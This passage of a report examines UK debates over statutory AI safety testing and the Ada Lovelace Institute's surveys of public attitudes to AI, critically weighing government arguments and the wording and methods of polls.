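| Compel access for testing | Companies decide whether AISI can test a model | No statutory power over access; no independent verification of safety claims |
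| Set conditions for release | Companies decide when a model is ready | No required evidence of safety before release; weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Intervene after harm | AISI has no enforcement powers, and sector regulators act only in their own fields | No power to restrict or halt deployment; no mandatory reporting of incidents |

Besides these three powers, the committee wanted better protection for whistleblowers and controls on how companies use models internally before release. It also thought the UK might need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

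The government was due to respond to the human rights committee by 14 November but had not published a response by the end of the month. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, organisations and experts complained to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that his government was overlooking AI's effects on human rights.

On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help the government investigate AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is more alarmed, and argues that the clause would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, require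 them to test their models and penalise those that refused, with very little parliamentary scrutiny. On that reading, the government was asking for part of what the institute wants, but only for cybersecurity.

### The case against a new law

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he argued Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain.

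The legal argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the position. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copyright law therefore offers little protection against models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, which are the institute's main concern.

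Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a better argument against mandatory testing on BBC television on 6 December. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had called for developers to let independent researchers test advanced models before releasing them. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds rejected a legal requirement, arguing that American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models, so a British law would do little to restrain them and could deprive Britain of access to technology it needs for its own defence.

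There is some evidence for this. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. The EU has a general AI law, which the Ada Lovelace Institute had urged European governments to approve, and the UK does not. The four-point difference suggests that such a law has a real but fairly modest effect on releases. The effect might be larger in Britain, though, because it is a much smaller market and companies would lose less by staying away.

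The institute's *Safety first?* had addressed this risk in 2024, arguing that Britain could make access for testers a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people, while trying to align its rules with those of the US and EU. The institute has also argued that clear rules give businesses the confidence to adopt AI. These are reasonable replies to a company concerned about sales, but they don't fully answer Reynolds's worry about security, because even a short delay could matter if attackers already have a powerful model that British defenders lack.

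Avoiding regulation has not guaranteed access to AI models either. In June 2026 the US government required licences before Anthropic could release its two most advanced models to foreigners. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the controls ended on 1 July. In a paper publicised by the University of Surrey, researchers recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

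Reynolds's objection is strongest against a power to hold back a release, because that would directly delay British users' access. It is weaker against compulsory testing, at least for companies that already let AISI test their models, and weaker still against a power to act after harm occurs. His government's cyber amendment also makes it harder to argue that Britain cannot regulate foreign developers on its own.

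Ministers would rather seek an international agreement first. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before those talks finish. Testing remains voluntary and the government has not committed to changing that, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

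## What has it found about public attitudes to AI?

Since 2019 the institute has repeatedly found that people in the UK like some uses of AI much more than others, and that most want rules for it. The institute now cites this demand for rules to argue that ministers' approach to AI doesn't match what the public wants.

The Ada Lovelace Institute gives two main reasons for treating public opinion as evidence for policy. One is democratic. Its *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) warns of an "AI-cracy", in which a small, privileged group controls how AI develops and who governs it. The other, practical reason is that people may reject AI, or turn against it, if they get less protection than they expect.

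The institute studies public opinion through surveys, which measure how common a view is, and through citizens' juries and councils. The juries and councils take much longer and involve far fewer people, but they can show what participants think after hearing evidence, and why.

### Facial recognition

The institute published its first survey, *Beyond face value*, in September 2019. YouGov had questioned 4,109 adults from its volunteer panel online that July. In *Fostering an informed public dialogue*, the institute calls it the first survey of public opinion on facial recognition and reports that a majority wanted restrictions. Fifty-five per cent wanted police use restricted, but most people accepted the technology where it had a clear public benefit.

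The Citizens' Biometrics Council was an attempt to find out which restrictions people would choose if they had time to study the subject, which a survey like this can't show. During 2020, 50 members of the public spent about 60 hours on the question, at first in person and then online because of the pandemic. They heard from experts, including people who develop, use and regulate biometric systems, and wrote 30 recommendations. The main ones were for broader legislation, an independent body with real authority, and minimum standards for designing and using the technology.

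Fifty people can't represent the country, and whoever chooses the speakers has some influence over the result. The council is better evidence that ordinary people can agree on fairly detailed rules than that the public as a whole would choose the same ones.

*Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025), written for the institute, looked at what people in several UK communities think of AI and what they think is good for the places they live in. O'Keeffe believed it was the first study of how place and community affect people's expectations of AI, which national surveys can easily miss.

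### The two national surveys

The institute ran its two largest surveys with the Alan Turing Institute. Both used random-probability panels, meaning that the polling firm invites members at random, so the samples are less likely to over-represent people who enjoy surveys or already care about the subject. Most people answered online, and interviewers phoned those who didn't use the internet or preferred a call.

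| | Published in 2023 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | November and December 2022 | October and November 2024 |
| Sample | 4,010 adults in Great Britain | 3,513 adults in the UK |
| Panel | Kantar Public Voice | NatCen Opinion Panel |
| Uses of AI covered | 17, of which each person saw nine | Eight, six of them repeated |
| See AI for cancer detection as beneficial | 88% | 86% |
| See police facial recognition as beneficial | 86% | 91% |
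| Concerned about AI in welfare decisions | 44% | 59% |
| Concerned about driverless cars | 72% | 75% |
| Worried that police facial recognition will gather and share personal data | 38% | 56% |
| Laws and regulations would make them more comfortable | 62% | 72% |
| A way to appeal would make them more comfortable | 59% | 65% |

People saw about as much benefit in AI as before, but were more worried about it. The institute reports that concern rose for all six uses of AI covered in both surveys, while NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* counts five. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after fieldwork for the first survey began, so that survey mostly describes opinion before chatbots became widely known. By late 2024, 40 per cent of people had used one.

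The institute warns that these comparisons indicate trends but are not conclusive. It surveyed different people each time, changed panels, and added Northern Ireland. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise of 10 or 15 points in samples this large, but some of the increase could come from the change of panel.

The share of people who would make an independent regulator responsible for safe AI rose from 41 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024, but this probably doesn't reflect a change in opinion. In 2022 people could choose no more than two organisations. The 2024 percentages seem too high for that limit to have still applied, and people choose more organisations when they are allowed to.

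### It depends what the AI is for

The institute asked about specific uses because "AI" means different things to different people. For each use, it scored benefit and concern from 0 to 3 and subtracted the concern score from the benefit score. A positive average means people saw more benefit than cause for concern.

In the 2025 survey, cancer detection scored 1.34 and police facial recognition 1.17. General chatbots such as ChatGPT scored 0.38, but mental health chatbots scored −0.56. Welfare decisions and driverless cars also scored below zero, and robotic care assistants were just below it. People could support a system and still worry about it. Most thought cancer detection tools were a good idea, but 64 per cent worried that doctors would rely on them too heavily.

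Asking about specific uses of AI is a strength of the surveys. Nesta, an innovation charity, commissioned a poll of more than 2,000 adults that asked about AI in public services more generally. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that 41 per cent thought AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it. Some of those people would presumably still want a hospital to use it to find a tumour.

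The results also depend on how the pollster describes each use. Only 18 per cent of people in the 2025 survey had heard of AI for assessing welfare claims, so most were reacting to the description they had just read. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, did not describe the uses neutrally. Respondents read that a cancer tool gives a doctor a prediction, but that many welfare claims go no further until a computer has marked the person as eligible. They may have been objecting to the computer's power over the claim as much as to AI in welfare.

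In both of the institute's surveys, people saw more benefit than concern in AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. But the UK government's regular tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found the public averse to this use. The government had asked people to choose between pairs of applications, and a use that seems acceptable by itself can look bad next to a better one.

### Income and ethnicity

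The first survey included only 90 Black respondents, too few for reliable estimates. For the second, the institute recruited more Black and Asian people, people on low incomes and people with few digital skills. It wanted at least 380 Black and 380 Asian respondents. It got 433 Asian respondents but only 198 Black respondents, even after inviting every Black member of the panel.

Police facial recognition concerned 57 per cent of Black people and 52 per cent of Asian people, compared with 39 per cent of the public. AI in welfare decisions concerned 71 per cent of Black people, compared with 59 per cent overall. With 198 respondents, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so these differences are probably real, though their exact size is uncertain.

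But 80 per cent of both Black and Asian people thought general chatbots were beneficial, compared with 63 per cent of the public. Their worries were about particular uses rather than AI in general, especially uses where a mistake could lead to a false accusation or a lost benefit.

Income had a more consistent effect. People on low incomes saw less net benefit in most of the technologies, even after the institute controlled for age, sex, education, ethnicity and digital skills. The institute suggests that they may fear unfair decisions about loans and benefits. This is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. They were also slightly less concerned than average about general chatbots (42 against 47 per cent), so fear of unfair treatment can't fully explain their views.

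### From a question about comfort to "out of step"

The institute's best-known figure is the 72 per cent of people who said in 2024 that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI technologies being used. Laws and regulations were also the most popular answer in 2022, when 62 per cent chose them. In the 2022 survey, people could choose as many options as they liked from a list, and this one covered both legal bans on particular uses and rules for how people use AI in general.

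The question did not ask whether Parliament should pass a new law, or mention any cost. Somebody could tick the box because they wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, or because they liked the idea of rules and assumed Britain already had them. The option also combined banning some uses with guiding all of them, and a person might want only one of these.

The institute soon described the result in stronger terms. It announced the first survey under the headline *Majority of British public support 'laws and regulations'*. The headline on its 2025 announcement, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, was accurate, but the institute then treated the figure as public demand for regulation and contrasted it with the government's inaction. In December 2025, Parker wrote that "the public have never wanted regulation more", a historical claim based on two surveys.

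The 72 per cent figure shows that rules would reassure most people, and according to a NatCen press release this is true across the political spectrum. It doesn't support the charge that the government is out of step. Ministers could reply that existing regulators' rules already count.

The institute's later polling is much better evidence because its questions were directly about regulation. It covered 1,928 UK adults in late 2025, though neither Parker's article nor the press release names the polling firm or explains how the sample was chosen. The results were out by 5 December. *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025) noted that the technology secretary had effectively ruled out a general AI bill the day before.

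The main findings were:

- 89 per cent thought it important that AI is regulated independently
- 89 per cent wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of AI that causes harm, and 82 per cent wanted mandatory safety testing
- 84 per cent worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public's
- only 38 per cent thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules

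These preferences clearly differed from ministers' policy of voluntary testing, with no general power to withdraw a harmful model. In a press release that Digital Information World republished as *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), the institute said that policy was "increasingly" out of step with public attitudes. It is harder to show that the gap had grown, because the institute had not asked most of these questions before.

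Parker describes the 89 per cent figure as the share of people who think independent regulation is important. A group of existing regulators could provide such regulation. The press release, however, described the figure as support for "an independent regulator for AI, equipped with enforcement powers". The Conservative peer Lord Holmes then cited it in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (2026) as support for the single AI Authority in his private member's bill. The question as Parker describes it was broader than whether to create a single authority, though the public may well want one.

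### Do people want regulation more than other things?

The institute asked about trade-offs to try to address the usual objection to polls like these, that regulation appeals to people only until they have to give something up for it. Parker reports that almost three-quarters would limit or ban some uses of AI for ethical or social reasons, even if those uses would help the economy, and that 89 per cent agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are "proved to be safe, even if this slows things down".

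The second statement is too easy to agree with. Few people will say they want unsafe products, and "slows things down" is a vaguer drawback than a lost job or a longer wait for treatment. The statement also sets a standard that testing alone cannot meet, according to the institute's own work on evaluations.

ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a lower figure from a separate survey that asked a less demanding version of the question. Two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. That is still a large majority, and a more believable estimate of how many people would accept slower development in exchange for regulation.

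Another independent survey, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights' *UK Compass*, also found that UK adults were worried about AI and favoured more active regulation. YouGov questioned 2,911 people for it in December 2025, the same month the institute published its polling.

Different wording can still produce a different headline. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reports a 2024 poll of more than 2,000 adults in which 56 per cent said policymakers should be cautious about making new laws. ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, chose a question that made restraint sound sensible. The institute's question made delay sound sensible in much the same way, and many people probably agree with both.

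None of these figures shows how the public ranks AI regulation against the health service, housing or the cost of living. People can want an AI regulator without considering the issue when they vote. The institute compared safety with faster or more profitable AI, but ministers also have to decide whether an AI bill deserves parliamentary time that another bill could use.

### What if people knew more?

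Low awareness is a problem for any survey of this kind, but in 2023 the institute argued against dismissing public concern as ignorance, because people who knew about targeted advertising were more worried about it than people who didn't. Its second survey weakens this argument. For six of the eight uses, people who had heard of the technology were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns. The exceptions were police facial recognition and general chatbots. This doesn't prove that learning about AI makes people like it, since enthusiasts may read more about it, but some concern might fade if people knew more.

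Deliberation is a better test of public attitudes than polling because participants learn about the subject before they decide. In *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026), the Health Foundation combined a national poll with a deliberative exercise across the UK. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that people saw significant potential benefits but put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption. The biometrics council had also asked for stronger oversight after hearing the evidence. So the wish for regulation doesn't seem to depend on a lack of knowledge, at least in health care and biometrics.

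The institute's practical argument, that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, is less well supported by the evidence. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from autumn 2026, found that half of Britons use it every week anyway. But choosing to ask a chatbot for a recipe differs from having a benefits office use AI on your claim, and Parker's evidence is mostly about organisations. She cites a study by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust in which a large majority of GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. Distrust may slow adoption more in surgeries and police forces than among people using AI on their phones.

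The Tony Blair Institute similarly concluded from an Ipsos poll of 3,727 adults that public trust in AI is low. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*, it recommended safety testing, proportionate regulation and a national campaign to improve attitudes to AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute would prefer to change policy rather than try to change public attitudes.
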